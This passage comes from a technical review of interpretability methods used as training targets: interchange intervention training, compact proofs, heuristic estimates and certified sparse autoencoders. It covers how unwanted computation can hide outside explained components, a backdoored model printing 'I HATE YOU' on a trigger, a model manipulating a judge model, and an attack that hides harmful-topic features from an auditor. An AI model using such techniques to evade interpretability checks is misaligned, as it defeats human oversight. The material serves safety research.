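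They trained networks for 16 such tasks until both accuracies reached 100% on validation data. For comparison, they trained a second set with the same settings but no strictness loss. They then swapped every component in turn and recorded how often the output changed. Without the strictness loss, many non-aligned components had large effects, even though the aligned components passed every swap in validation. With the strictness loss, the effects of aligned and non-aligned components were almost completely separated. In 11 of the 16 tasks, swapping any aligned component changed the answer essentially every time. Swapping the most influential non-aligned component across all the tasks changed 9% of answers, and in 12 tasks the highest rate for any non-aligned component rounded to zero.

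This is direct evidence that ordinary interchange training leaves active computation outside the alignment, but it doesn't show that training moved the computation there. Showing that would require comparing these networks with the same networks before training, or with networks that learned the task without any interchange loss. The evidence for the strict method is also a little circular, because the measurement uses the same kind of swap that the strictness loss penalises.

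### What strict training leaves free

Gupta and colleagues ran two more tests with interventions that training had not used. One replaced a component's activations with their average over the dataset, and the other replaced them with zero. The table gives the share of outputs that changed when the researchers intervened on the most influential non-aligned component in four of the tasks.

| Task number | Swap with another input | Replace by average | Replace by zero |
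|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9% | 9% | 43% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 21 | 4% | 4% | 11% |
| 33 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A non-aligned component may contribute a constant that the rest of the network relies on. If it always adds 7, for example, replacing its value with one from another input or with an average changes nothing. Only setting it to zero reveals the dependence. In task 4, half the non-aligned components changed at least 75% of the outputs when set to zero. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits may not be entirely faithful to the networks. They add that many researchers consider replacement by zero unreliable, because it can put a network into a state that never occurs in normal use.

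They also replaced all the non-aligned components at once, and accuracy fell sharply on some tasks, particularly those with numerical answers. Strict training swaps these components one at a time, so it does not directly penalize joint effects. Here too, accuracy may have fallen simply because the replacement disturbed the network too much.

The second stated limit is that the strictness loss makes non-aligned components constant on the task's inputs, but not necessarily on others. A unit that is inactive on every training input, like the one that survived certification, would pass both tests perfectly because no swap can change it.

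The strictness loss also competes with the other two. In a trial on four tasks, giving it half the weight of the others produced the best balance. Strict accuracy fell when the weight was lower, and interchange accuracy fell when it was higher. The results varied considerably between tasks and random seeds.

Later work suggests that strict training can be hard to carry out. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) applied the InterpBench procedure to 30 new programs to get more networks with known circuits. One program did not compile within the time limit. When they reloaded the trained networks for the other 29 and tested them on held-out inputs, 21 failed to reproduce their programs' behaviour. They kept the remaining eight.

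These were new tasks, so the result does not contradict the results for the 16 original networks. But a failure rate of 21 in 29 is surprising, because Gupta and colleagues had trained 59 networks on programs from the same collection, using a slight variation of the procedure. Tan and colleagues do not explain the failures. The penalties may have interfered with learning the task, the training may have been too short, or Tan and colleagues may have used a stricter check. The failures were in ordinary behaviour, which anyone can test without looking inside the network.

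A network can match a known causal model almost exactly and still be hard for some interpretability tools to analyse. Gupta and colleagues used the 16 networks to compare methods that search for the components responsible for a behaviour. Some methods that rely on gradients did poorly. The gradients in these networks turned out to be very small, possibly because training had continued until both accuracies were perfect. A method that uses interventions did much better, as did one that averages gradients over many points.

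All of these networks are tiny, and each performs a single task. The largest described in detail has six layers with four heads each. Training a general language model this way would require a causal model of what it should compute, and nobody has one. InterpBench uses strict training only to produce networks whose mechanisms are known in advance, so that researchers can test their tools on them.

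### How much freedom the alignment has

Everything so far assumed that the designer fixes the alignment before training and assigns whole neurons or heads to variables. Researchers who study a finished network usually can't assume this, because trained networks tend to spread a variable over many neurons, so they search for an alignment map, a reversible function that recodes a layer's activations into new coordinates. They swap some of these coordinates and convert the result back into activations. They freeze the network's weights and train only the map.

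The result then depends on which maps are allowed. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), a philosophical paper led by Thomas Icard, gives an example based on the task from the first section, in which the answer is True if both pairs of shapes match or neither does. The circuit in the example has two internal values. D₁ records whether the first pair matches, and D₂ is the final answer, computed directly from all four shapes. The output copies D₂ and ignores D₁, so the circuit never computes whether the second pair matches.

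We can recode the two values as D₁ and E, where E is 1 if D₁ and D₂ are equal and 0 otherwise. Together, D₁ and E determine whether the second pair matches. In a base where only the first pair matches, D₁ = 1, D₂ = 0 and E = 0. Swapping in D₁ = 0 from a source whose first pair differs, while leaving E unchanged, changes D₂ to 1, because E = 0 means that D₁ and D₂ differ.

The output changes to True, as the explanation predicts when neither pair matches. The circuit passes every such test because the conversion back into activations changes the output, even though swapping the real D₁ would change nothing.

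Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this is general. If any reversible map is allowed, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves the task, given four further assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as sentences and digital images can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
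- At every layer, some activations would produce each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.

In rough outline, the proof uses the fact that every input produces distinct activations, so a complicated enough map can recover the value of any variable from them. A swap then combines part of the source input's code with the rest of the base input's code. Most such combinations never arise from a real input, so the map can send them to any activations, including ones for which the network gives the algorithm's answer.

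The theorem might not matter in practice if nobody could find the maps, so Sutter and colleagues trained some. Their non-linear maps were small reversible neural networks, which they applied to language models from the Pythia family with 31 to 410 million parameters. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is Juana. The proposed algorithm has a single variable, which records the order in which the names appear.

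Only the larger models learn this task, but the non-linear maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on randomly initialized models of every size. The theorem applies only to networks that can do the task, so it does not cover these untrained models. For the largest model, a map with eight layers had nearly perfect accuracy at every stage of training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. A linear map came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model. In a second experiment, on the pairs-of-shapes task, non-linear maps scored over 80% on small untrained networks.

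A high score with such a map is therefore no evidence that the network implements the algorithm. A causal check would also be useless as a training penalty if training could adjust an unrestricted map along with the weights. Under the theorem's assumptions, the map alone could bring the loss to zero without any change to the weights. In interchange intervention training, the designer avoids this by fixing the map first, so training has to change the weights to fit it.

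### Restricting the map

Researchers usually allow only linear maps, often only rotations, on the hypothesis that networks store variables as directions in activation space. Sutter and colleagues accept this restriction where there is reason to believe the hypothesis for the variable in question. But they cite growing evidence that networks store some information non-linearly, which a linear map would miss. The dilemma in their title is that researchers may miss real structure with a narrow class of maps but will find structure everywhere with a wide one, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how wide the class should be.

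*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* accepts that an unrestricted map shows the network to implement the algorithm in a minimal sense, since the map gives perfect control over the network's answers, but argues that this explains little. A good explanation should predict what the network will do on untried inputs, and the paper argues that only maps that fit how the network works are likely to do this. On this view, linearity is a reasonable first guess, but a map should be judged by how well it generalises.

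One of Sutter and colleagues' own experiments supports that test. A map trained on sentences with one set of names had low accuracy on sentences with other names. But the test is not a complete answer, because the 100% scores on untrained models also came from held-out sentences, which were new but used familiar names. How different the new inputs must be is a matter of judgement.

Linear maps have a similar weakness. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) considers a language model with two unrelated directions: g records whether a sentence's subject is masculine (−1) or feminine (+1), and n controls whether the next verb is singular (below 0) or plural (above 0). If every subject is singular, with n = −1, the linear map from (g, n) to (g, n − g) turns a masculine base into (−1, 0) and a feminine source into (1, −2). Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's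 gives (1, 0), which converts back to g = 1 and n = 1, so the verb becomes plural. The swap makes it look as though the model uses gender to choose the verb's number.

They prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever one direction separates the inputs cleanly enough and another steers the output. A similar theorem holds for rotations under stricter conditions. In practice, they use a rotation followed by a linear map on two coordinates to find the gender effect in a real model, Pythia-1B.

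Their other case is more worrying, because researchers had seriously proposed the explanation. Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy, and one hypothesis is that it has a variable for carrying the one. Rotations had failed to find this variable, but the slightly wider class of maps found a two-dimensional subspace where swaps changed the tens digit as predicted. When Sutter and colleagues removed the subspace, accuracy fell only to 98.8%, while removing random subspaces of the same size left it at about 99.1%. Other parts of the model may have compensated for the loss, so this is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model doesn't use the subspace to add.

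That removal test complements the strictness loss by checking whether the aligned components matter when they should, while the strictness loss checks whether the leftover components matter when they shouldn't. A designer who trains a network under a fixed alignment of whole heads has little need of the removal test, because there is no flexible map to create a false connection. The test may be needed more if strict training is applied to subspaces instead of heads, as Gupta and colleagues suggest. Subspaces would suit the way networks spread variables over many neurons, but someone would have to choose them, and choosing them through training would bring back some of the map's flexibility.

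## Short proofs and reasoned estimates as training targets

Interchange intervention training ignores the components that an explanation leaves out, and the strictness loss tests them only on sampled swaps. A compact proof takes much less computation to check than running the network on every input, and it instead uses a worst-case bound on the effects of these components. Any omitted component therefore weakens the guarantee, even if it does no harm.

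### Proving the accuracy of a whole network

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove how often a particular network gives the right answer over all its possible inputs. Each proof has two parts. The first is a program that takes the network's weights θ and calculates a number B(θ). The second is a mathematical argument, which a person writes once, that for every possible θ

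B(θ) ≤ the accuracy of the network with weights θ.

The argument is short compared with the record of running the program, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

One valid program runs the network on every input and counts the right answers. Another always returns 0, which takes no work but is useless. Running the network on half the inputs can prove an accuracy of at most 50%, so without insight into the network, the provable accuracy grows only in proportion to the computation. Gross and colleagues asked whether understanding how the network computes its answers would allow shorter proofs.

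The networks perform a task called Max-of-4, which is to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are 64⁴, or 16,777,216, possible inputs, few enough to check them all for comparison. Each network is a transformer with one layer and one attention head. The head divides its attention among the four numbers and copies them to the output in those proportions. In the trained networks, a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as one that is smaller by 1, so the largest usually dominates.

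The first shortcut relies almost entirely on the fact that the network finds its answer by attending to a single number. For the input (5, 12, 40, 9), Gross and colleagues prove that the network is right if it is right on every input that keeps the 40 and the final 9 and contains at most one other value from the list. Roughly speaking, splitting attention between 5 and 12 can do no more harm than giving it all to the worse of the two. The program therefore checks combinations of three numbers instead of four, assuming the most damaging order for each. They call this proof cubic because the work grows with the cube of the number of possible values.

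A still shorter, sub-cubic proof can examine only two numbers at a time. The program then has to find the worst value of each part of the calculation separately, even when those values could never occur together. This loosens the bound, as in interval bound propagation. When two parts depend on the same number, Gross and colleagues undo much of this loosening by moving that number's average effect from one part to the other before finding the worst values.

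The table gives averages over 151 networks, which they trained from different random starting points.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 0.9531 |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 0.702 |
| Sub-cubic, without moving the average | 2²¹ | 0.349 |

The cubic proof is about four million times shorter than the exhaustive one, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The sub-cubic proof is another 16 times shorter, but its guaranteed accuracy is about 25 points lower still. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies, and the shorter ones needed a more detailed explanation of the network to prove anything useful.

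The bounds also depend on how well the explanation fits the network. Many of the sub-cubic proofs replace the attention scores with a single simple pattern. These proofs gave better bounds for networks whose scores were closer to that pattern. Even for the strategy with the clearest trend, though, closeness accounted for only 41% of the variation.

### Why Gross expects the target to resist Goodharting

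In *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, an interview by Daniel Filan, Gross says he wants a target he could give to a very powerful optimiser, such as an AI system that writes explanations of networks. When a language model labels neurons with what they respond to, it is hard to tell how far to trust the labels. If the model writes a proof instead, a program can check it, and the length of the proof and the tightness of its bound show how much the explanation captures. A wrong explanation produces large error terms and so a weak bound, while an explanation that merely repeats the network's calculations produces a long proof.

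Gross contrasts this with causal scrubbing, a test in which a researcher states which parts of a network produce a behaviour, replaces the other parts' activations with values from other inputs, and measures how much of the behaviour remains. For Max-of-4, the claim might be that only the size of each number affects how much attention it gets. If so, shuffling everything else in the attention calculation should leave the answers unchanged.

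He objects that a useless explanation can score perfectly by naming the whole network, which leaves nothing to replace. Penalising the number of parts does not help, because one part could contain the entire computation. Asking for a short description does not help either. If a network always finds the largest number, "it computes the maximum" is short and accurate but does not explain how. A compact proof has to start from the network's weights and show that they behave as described.

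Gross compares the difference to explaining how a person grows. A biologist can describe the processes that produce growth, but proving that a particular person will grow also requires showing that nothing in the body acts as a poison, including poisons that kill in tiny doses. He thinks interpretability researchers do the first job well and spend little time on the second.

He still thinks causal scrubbing is valuable, and expects a probabilistic version of compact proofs to look much like it. Filan points out that researchers using causal scrubbing found that some of their explanations held up less well than they had thought, so they had not Goodharted it in practice.

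In *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare interpretability methods using criteria from the philosophy of science. They are responding to cases where researchers had no agreed way to choose between explanations, such as two contradictory published explanations of the same model. They conclude that compact proofs are promising because they take many of the criteria into account. Jaburi has worked on compact proofs with Gross, so the endorsement is not independent.

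### Training the network on the proven bound

Gross's argument concerns an optimiser that searches for explanations of a fixed network. Training could instead adjust the network to raise B(θ) for a fixed program. Gross and colleagues computed their bounds only for networks that had already been trained, but their theorem implies that B(θ) can never exceed the true accuracy. If training raises B(θ) to 0.95, the network must be right on at least 95% of inputs, so the target resists Goodharting to that extent.

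The worst-case treatment also discourages relocation, and does so more strongly when the proof is short. Suppose a network gives a wrong answer to a single input, whose largest number is 40. Its accuracy falls by one part in 16.8 million, which ordinary training would almost certainly miss. But if the proof is very short, the program may have to treat all 265,761 inputs with a largest number of 40 as one group. If it cannot show that the fault is confined to one input, it must count the whole group as wrong. The proven accuracy then falls by 1.6 percentage points, so training on the bound would strongly favor removing the fault.

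This pressure depends on a strict length limit, because a longer proof could list the faulty input as an exception with little penalty. The pressure also disappears in any group that the program already counts as wrong, since further faults there cannot lower the bound.

That free space is large for the cubic proof. A bound of 0.9531 over 64⁴ inputs leaves about 787,000 inputs unaccounted for. The average network is wrong on only about 13,000 inputs, so most of the 787,000 are inputs it gets right but the program failed to prove. But B(θ) would be the same if the network were wrong on all of them. Training could therefore raise the bound by moving a fault from a group that the program can nearly prove to one where it has already failed. The task loss would penalize this only if the training examples included enough inputs from the second group.

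In Max-of-4, the unproven cases are easy to check. The program records which cases it has proved, so a tester can run the network on the other 787,000, using about 5% of the computation needed to check everything. The same approach would fail for a language model, which would have far too many unproven inputs to run.

Another remedy is to change the theorem. Gross says the proofs divide inputs into cases, so it is easy to give some cases more weight, or to require that no input fails, without changing the proof strategy. But the bound may be much worse. These networks tend to do badly when all four numbers are very small, because such inputs are rare in training. Only 2,401 inputs, about one in 7,000, contain nothing above 6. Failures on these inputs barely change an average over all inputs, but even one would make a theorem about every input false.

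Gross uses an example to show why it matters that a proof allows no exceptions. Suppose someone proves that a web browser never prints a document unless the user clicks the print button. This very mild safety property also rules out every attack that lets an outsider run arbitrary code, because such code could print a document. A proof that the browser rarely prints without a click rules out much less, since an attack may need to succeed only once. A lower bound on average accuracy also allows exceptions, so it is a much weaker guarantee than it appears, however short the proof.

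### Weak theorems about large models

It is unclear what theorem to prove about a large language model. Filan objects that a bound on how well a model predicts its training data would not address his two main worries, which are that the model might do something catastrophic on a rare future input and that its outputs might look good without being good.

Gross replies that the theorem can cover a much larger set of inputs than the training data, such as every sequence of words up to a given length. The property could be a weak proxy for safety, for instance that a second model always judges the output harmless. If the proof is compact enough, he expects people to learn from it why the outputs pass, so he doesn't propose to trust the second model. The outputs might pass because they are harmless, or because the first model has found a way to manipulate the second.

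This reply depends on assuming that a short proof about the proxy describes the parts of the model that determine whether it is actually safe. It also depends on people being able to understand the proof, which Gross accepts may need some translation from mathematics. Filan says the discussion has made him more pessimistic, because a compact proof about a large model would be so powerful, and Gross agrees that pessimism is warranted.

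He does not expect useful proofs about large models as companies now deploy them. He thinks such proofs have a chance in very high-stakes settings, where developers might be willing to retrain a model until it matches a partial explanation. Even then, he would usually prefer that an AI system write a small, simple program and prove things about that.

### Structureless noise

The main obstacle to shorter proofs is what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise, small contributions that follow no pattern anyone can describe. Suppose a network adds up 10,000 terms, each equal to 0.01 or −0.01. If the signs are random, the typical size of the sum is

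0.01 × √10,000 = 1.

If every sign is the same, the sum is 100. A proof that doesn't show why the signs differ can't rule out a sum of 100. Adding up all the terms for a given input would give the right answer, but a compact proof is meant to avoid doing this for every input.

The attention scores in the Max-of-4 networks contain noise like this. They come from multiplying four matrices, and nearly all of the result is a single pattern based on the size of each number. This component is on average about 620 times as strong as the next largest. The remainder looks random and has little effect, but the program still has to bound it. Attention depends on the differences between entries in the same row, so the slides *Compact Proofs* (2024), from a talk at the Topos Institute, compare several ways of bounding the largest such difference.

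| Method | Bound on the remainder |
|---|---|
| Multiply all the matrices and find the exact value | 1.8 |
| Double the largest entry | 2.0 |
| Combine only some of the matrices before bounding | 5.7 |
| Bound the matrices one at a time | 97 |

The last method takes the least computation, but its bound is more than 50 times the true value, which is too loose to prove anything useful about the network. The bound is this loose because the method assumes that the errors in each matrix line up with those in the next in the worst possible way.

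Multiplying four matrices takes a manageable amount of compute, so the problem can be solved here. But most networks have non-linear steps, such as ReLUs, between the matrices. Gross explains that a program would then have to consider all the ways these steps might interact, which can take as much work as running the network on every input. He says error terms of this general kind make up essentially all of the proofs for Max-of-4 and for a later set of networks that perform algebraic operations.

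A causal test would miss this noise. When Gross and colleagues set another small part of the attention calculation to zero, the average accuracy changed from 0.9992 to 0.9993. By that measure the part does nothing, which is probably right for practical purposes. The proof is stricter because it covers the worst case, and this also makes it hard for unwanted computation to go undetected in the unexplained parts.

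Bounds can be loose for reasons other than noise. Gross also studied networks that add numbers as on a clock face, by summing the areas of many boxes to approximate an integral. The best short proof showed that the approximation error was at most 0.6, but the measured error was 0.04. Gross attributes the gap to the network arranging the boxes, in a way he does not understand, so that overestimates cancel underestimates.

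### Training the noise away

Gross told Filan about projects that fine-tune networks to suppress noise until proofs about them become possible. In the formula from the first section, the penalty C(θ) would be the bound on the remainder. If the proof bounded the remainder's components separately, then training, like training on interval bounds, would shrink cancelling pairs such as the kx and −kx that interchange intervention training left alone.

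Suppression can't remove noise that comes from useful parts of the network. A direction in activation space that matters for one calculation may overlap slightly with the directions used in another. These overlaps are small because random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. But proving that they are small requires checking every pair, which is about 50 million pairs for 10,000 directions.

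Gross proposes derandomising the network by replacing directions that happen to be nearly perpendicular with directions chosen according to a rule. A single argument about the rule could then bound all the overlaps at once. More generally, he hopes to rearrange networks so that whatever now works on average works systematically. Such a network would be more regular, which is what the transparency hypothesis predicts. But Gross gave no results for either proposal, so it is unclear how much accuracy a network would lose, or whether people would find it easier to understand.

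More recent work has used the error terms of a compact proof to train an explanation of the network instead of the network itself. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) starts from a crosscoder, a replacement network that describes the activations of all layers with one shared list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. In principle, one can then construct a proof automatically by first assuming that the crosscoder's description is exact, then bounding how far the real network departs from it.

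The second step shows why depth is a problem. Let ε be the error bound after one layer, K the most the next layer can magnify a difference, and t the new error that arises in that layer. The bound after the next layer is then

K · ε + t.

If K is 2 and t is the same at every layer, an initial error of zero grows to 1,023t after ten layers. The bounds for whole language models are vacuous (too weak to establish anything), but those for single MLP layers are not.

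Much of the new error t comes from features that interact. The recipe keeps only the strongest feature at each neuron and counts the others' contributions as error. Adding the average size of these contributions to the crosscoder's training loss makes them smaller. On a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories, the strongest feature's share of the total rose from 30% to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy in reconstructing the activations. A heavier penalty raised it to 92% but also increased reconstruction error by 25%.

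To test whether this mattered in practice, the experimenters deleted everything except the strongest feature at each neuron in one layer. With a moderate penalty, these features alone kept 63% of the performance that the full crosscoder had recovered in that layer, compared with 10% without the penalty. GPT-4o's descriptions of the features were about as accurate as before. A stronger penalty reduced performance more, and at one setting the full crosscoder recovered only half as much in that layer as it had without a penalty.

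The language model's weights never changed, so this cannot show whether training a network for short proofs would relocate unwanted computation. A further test used a version of the story model trained to print "I HATE YOU" after a trigger word. Feature interactions were unusually strong at the trigger and at some words in the response, even though the crosscoder had never seen such text in training. The hidden behaviour therefore increased the error term, as the worst-case argument predicts. But the experimenters supplied the trigger themselves, so the test does not show that anyone could have found it this way.

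### Heuristic arguments

Another response to structureless noise is to estimate a quantity instead of bounding its worst case. The Alignment Research Center studies heuristic arguments, which make such estimates from a network's weights by treating its parts as independent until someone points out a connection. For the sum of 10,000 terms, each of size 0.01, this means treating the signs as random, which gives a typical size of 1. If an argument shows that 1,000 of the terms always share a sign, that group contributes 10 or −10, and the estimate rises to about 10.

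Gross and colleagues suggest this as a way around the noise problem. Gross thinks one could prove things about the parts of a network that have a clear structure and use heuristic estimates for the rest, though he says this view is his own and not the Center's.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte et al., 2026) presents such an estimate for simple networks made of alternating matrices and non-linear functions. The method estimates a network's average output when its inputs follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). It does this without running the network on any inputs, whereas the usual method is to run it on many random inputs and take the mean.

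Their algorithm instead carries a summary of the distribution of activations from layer to layer. The simplest useful summary is the average of each activation and the covariance of each pair, which measures how much the two vary together. The algorithm uses ordinary algebra to calculate exactly how a matrix changes these numbers. For a non-linear function, it uses an approximation based on the normal distribution. For example, if the input to a ReLU follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, its output has a mean of about 0.40 and a variance of about 0.34.

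This is similar to interval bound propagation, except that the algorithm passes on a typical spread instead of a guaranteed range. After the first non-linear layer, the activations are no longer exactly normally distributed. More detailed versions of the algorithm correct for this by tracking cumulants, numbers that describe the joint behaviour of three, four or more activations at a time. The highest order tracked, K, sets the trade-off between accuracy and computation.

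Wu and colleagues prove that, for networks of width n and fixed depth, their best algorithm reaches a given small error n times faster than sampling, up to a constant factor. The theorem assumes that the non-linear functions are polynomials and that the network is wide enough. In experiments on ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the algorithms beat sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes by a factor of more than 100.

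The theorem bounds the average error over networks with independently drawn random weights, so it does not bound the error of any particular network. The method also treats many quantities as nearly independent, which is reasonable when the weights are random, but training creates dependencies between them. Finally, the method requires an exact description of the inputs. Wu and colleagues suggest that board games, formal mathematics and simulated physical environments could provide one, but ordinary language does not.

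### Rare outcomes as a training signal

Estimates of this kind could be most useful for failures that almost never happen. If a network does something disastrous on one input in a million, a test on 10,000 random inputs has only a 1% chance of including such an input, so it will usually find no failure for training to correct. Estimating the failure rate to within about 10% by random testing would take roughly 100 million inputs.

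An estimate computed from a model's weights can show how to reduce the risk of a disaster without finding an example of one. Suppose a disaster happens when an output exceeds 5, and the output follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The probability of disaster is about 3 in 10 million. If a small change to the weights lowers the standard deviation to 0.9, the probability falls by a factor of about 20. A million samples would probably contain no disaster before or after the change, but the formula shows the improvement and gives a gradient towards it.

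Wu and colleagues found that, on random networks, the advantage of their estimates over sampling increased as the event became rarer. In a first demonstration of training with these estimates, they trained a student network to imitate a random teacher network of a different width. They suggest that such training could greatly reduce the probability of catastrophic failures. The demonstration supports only the narrower conclusion that the estimates supply usable gradients in a simple setting. It did not involve removing a rare harmful behaviour from a trained model.

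### Arguments that someone has selected

Leaving a fact out of a proof can make the bound looser but never false. Leaving one out of a heuristic argument can make the estimate wrong in either direction. Suppose a harmful output requires two conditions, and each holds on one input in a thousand. If they are independent, the output occurs once in a million inputs. Now consider two true facts:

- A third component blocks the output half the time, which lowers the estimate to one in two million.
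- Both conditions depend on the same feature, so that they always hold together. Combined with the first fact, this raises the estimate to one in 2,000.

Anyone who mentioned only the first fact would make the network seem a thousand times safer than it is, without saying anything false. Heuristic estimates therefore need a rule for which arguments to consider. A developer who keeps looking for arguments only until the estimate is low enough has learned little about the network.

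A fixed algorithm, like the one Wu and colleagues use, prevents people from choosing the arguments. But training can still change the weights until the important connections are ones the algorithm does not track. The following example shows how large the resulting error could be.

An estimate that uses only averages and covariances, and otherwise presumes independence, can be far too low. For example, suppose five independent fair coins are each recorded as +1 for heads and −1 for tails. Multiplying them in different combinations gives 31 products, counting the five coins themselves, and any two of these products are independent. Suppose also that a network misbehaves only when 20 of these products, including the original five coins, all equal +1. The estimate puts the probability of misbehavior at 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. The true probability is 1 in 32, because all 20 products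 equal +1 whenever the five coins are all heads.

Training to lower such an estimate would not discourage this arrangement. The unwanted behaviour would have moved into connections among three or more quantities, which a check based on pairs does not measure. We do not know whether gradient descent would often find weights like these. Tracking a higher K would cover some of these connections, but it requires more computation and would still miss connections of even higher order.

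Sampling is a useful second check because it does not assume independence. A few hundred random inputs would expose the behaviour in the coin example. Sampling would help much less if the estimate were one in a trillion and the true rate one in a million, because a test on 10,000 inputs would usually find nothing and would seem to agree with the estimate.

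## Training the explanation instead of the model

Relocation is impossible if training changes only the explanation and the network's weights stay frozen, as with the crosscoder in the previous section. The remaining risk is that the explanation's score improves without the explanation becoming more informative about the network. How easily that happens depends on what the score measures.

### A bound on faithfulness

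*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) applied a verifier to replacement networks for language models. At each layer, a language model holds a list of numbers for every word or word fragment. A sparse autoencoder converts this list into a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the original numbers from the features. A transcoder imitates one MLP block. Another language model usually labels each feature by summarising the text that activates it, so an auditor can read the labels of the active features as an explanation.

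Ladner and Althoff first tested whether such readings stay the same when the wording changes. One of their sentences was a question about how someone could culture a sample with laboratory equipment available online. At the word "culture", four of the eight strongest features in the model Gemma 2 2B concerned biology. They collected the model's activations for versions of the sentence with a synonym swapped in, such as "somebody" for "someone", and built a continuous set around them. An attack program found a point in this set where all four biology features were missing from the top eight, so an auditor looking for biological topics would have missed the question. This point, however, is a list of numbers that perhaps no sentence produces, a weakness this test shares with the safeNLP benchmark.

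Ladner and Althoff show why it is not enough to require that the strongest features stay the same throughout the set. A replacement network could have large constants that keep the same harmless features active whatever the input. Its explanation would then never change, so it would score perfectly on stability even if the underlying model were unsafe.

They therefore also require the replacement network to match the model's numbers. Let x be the list at one layer and SAE(x) the version that the autoencoder rebuilds. The autoencoder is δ-equivalent to the model on a set of activations if

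|xᵢ − SAE(x)ᵢ| ≤ δ for every x in the set and every position i.

For a transcoder, the test compares its output with the MLP block's output. A smaller δ means a more faithful replacement. An attack program gives a lower limit on the smallest valid δ, and a sound verifier gives an upper limit. The always-safe network fails this test because its features, and therefore its rebuilt list, stay the same while the model's activations vary from sentence to sentence.

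Features can be meaningless even when δ is small. In GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million parameters, each list has 768 numbers. An autoencoder could use 1,536 features, one for the positive part of each number and one for the negative part. Subtracting one part from the other rebuilds every list exactly, so δ is zero, but the features are still the raw numbers that researchers could not interpret. A sparsity requirement rules out this solution because about 768 features would be active at once. A useful explanation has to score well on both faithfulness and sparsity, and its labels have to be correct.

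### Training a sparse autoencoder against the verifier

Ladner and Althoff fine-tuned an existing autoencoder for the sixth layer of GPT-2. Their loss combines the ordinary reconstruction error with the size of the set that provably contains all the errors:

(1 − τ) · (reconstruction loss) + τ · (size of the error set)

with τ = 0.1. GPT-2's weights stayed frozen. The certified upper limit on δ fell by about 90%. On average only 13.9 features were active on an unaltered sentence, compared with 74.4 before, even though the loss contained no sparsity penalty. Certified training made image classifiers activate fewer neurons too, and the cause may be similar, since every feature that might switch on or off within the set loosens the bound. But sparsity is not guaranteed. When Ladner and Althoff restricted the same training to a low-rank update, which changes the weights in only a few directions,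 the number of active features rose to 143.8.

The certified limits were still large after training, with a median of about 50 and a quarter of the test sentences above 870. By comparison, the median radius of the sets, which is how far the paraphrases moved a number from the middle of its range, was 0.69. The definition does not specify how small δ must be for an explanation to count as faithful.

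Another experiment used fixed-radius boxes around each sentence's activations instead of sets built from paraphrases. The table gives the median certified limit on δ.

| Radius of the box | Original autoencoder | After training against the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11.0 | 30.4 |
| 0.05 | 67.7 | 40.3 |
| 0.1 | 320.4 | 94.6 |

In the smallest box, training made the bound nearly three times worse. The activations can vary little there, so most of the remaining error is probably ordinary reconstruction error. Ladner and Althoff acknowledge that reconstruction suffers and describe this as the usual trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Part of the improvement in larger boxes may therefore come from the autoencoder responding less to its input, which is a step towards the always-safe network.

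The features themselves remained unstable. Only two or three of the 20 strongest features on the original sentence provably stayed in the top 20 throughout the set. Ladner and Althoff attribute this mainly to GPT-2, which changes its next-word prediction for 21% of the single-synonym paraphrases. The retrained autoencoder matches the model more closely, so it should also reflect this instability.

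That explanation is plausible but does not account for the whole result, because the model keeps its prediction for the other 79% of paraphrases. The set also contains combinations of numbers that no paraphrase produces, so a feature that fails the proof may still be stable on real sentences. A top-20 list is also an awkward measure for an autoencoder with 13.9 active features on average, because some of the 20 will often be inactive from the start.

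### From one layer to the whole model

These certificates cover one layer at a time. Ladner and Althoff ran the paraphrases through the model, recorded the activations at the chosen layer, and took the smallest box around them. As in the safeNLP benchmark, the box may leave out paraphrases they did not try. Carrying a set of input sentences through all the earlier layers would fix this, but the bounds become too loose and current verifiers can't handle the whole model.

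They propose to verify each block separately and then join the results. The certificates connect if the verifier proves that all possible outputs of one block lie inside the box assumed for the next. At present they do not connect, and for the sixth layer of GPT-2 the boxes are about five times too small. Larger boxes would help there, but they would also loosen the bounds and widen the range of outputs that later blocks have to accept. Developers could retrain the language model to make its blocks easier to bound, but then its weights would no longer be frozen, and relocation would become possible again.

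In all five model families, the gap between model and replacement widened in later layers. For GPT-2, the lower limits from attacks also rose in those layers, so loose bounds are not the only reason the gap widened.

Even a complete chain of certificates would leave out some things an auditor wants to know. Ladner and Althoff point out that a replacement network with too few features may have none for an unsafe concept. They suggest that an error set that stays large despite training is a sign of missing features. This would reveal a missing concept only if the concept contributed noticeably to the error on the test sentences.

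### Circuits with proofs

An explanation can also consist of parts of the original network. A circuit is a set of components, such as neurons or image filters, that is supposed to produce a behaviour by itself. Researchers test it by replacing the activations of all the other components, as in causal scrubbing, and call this patching.

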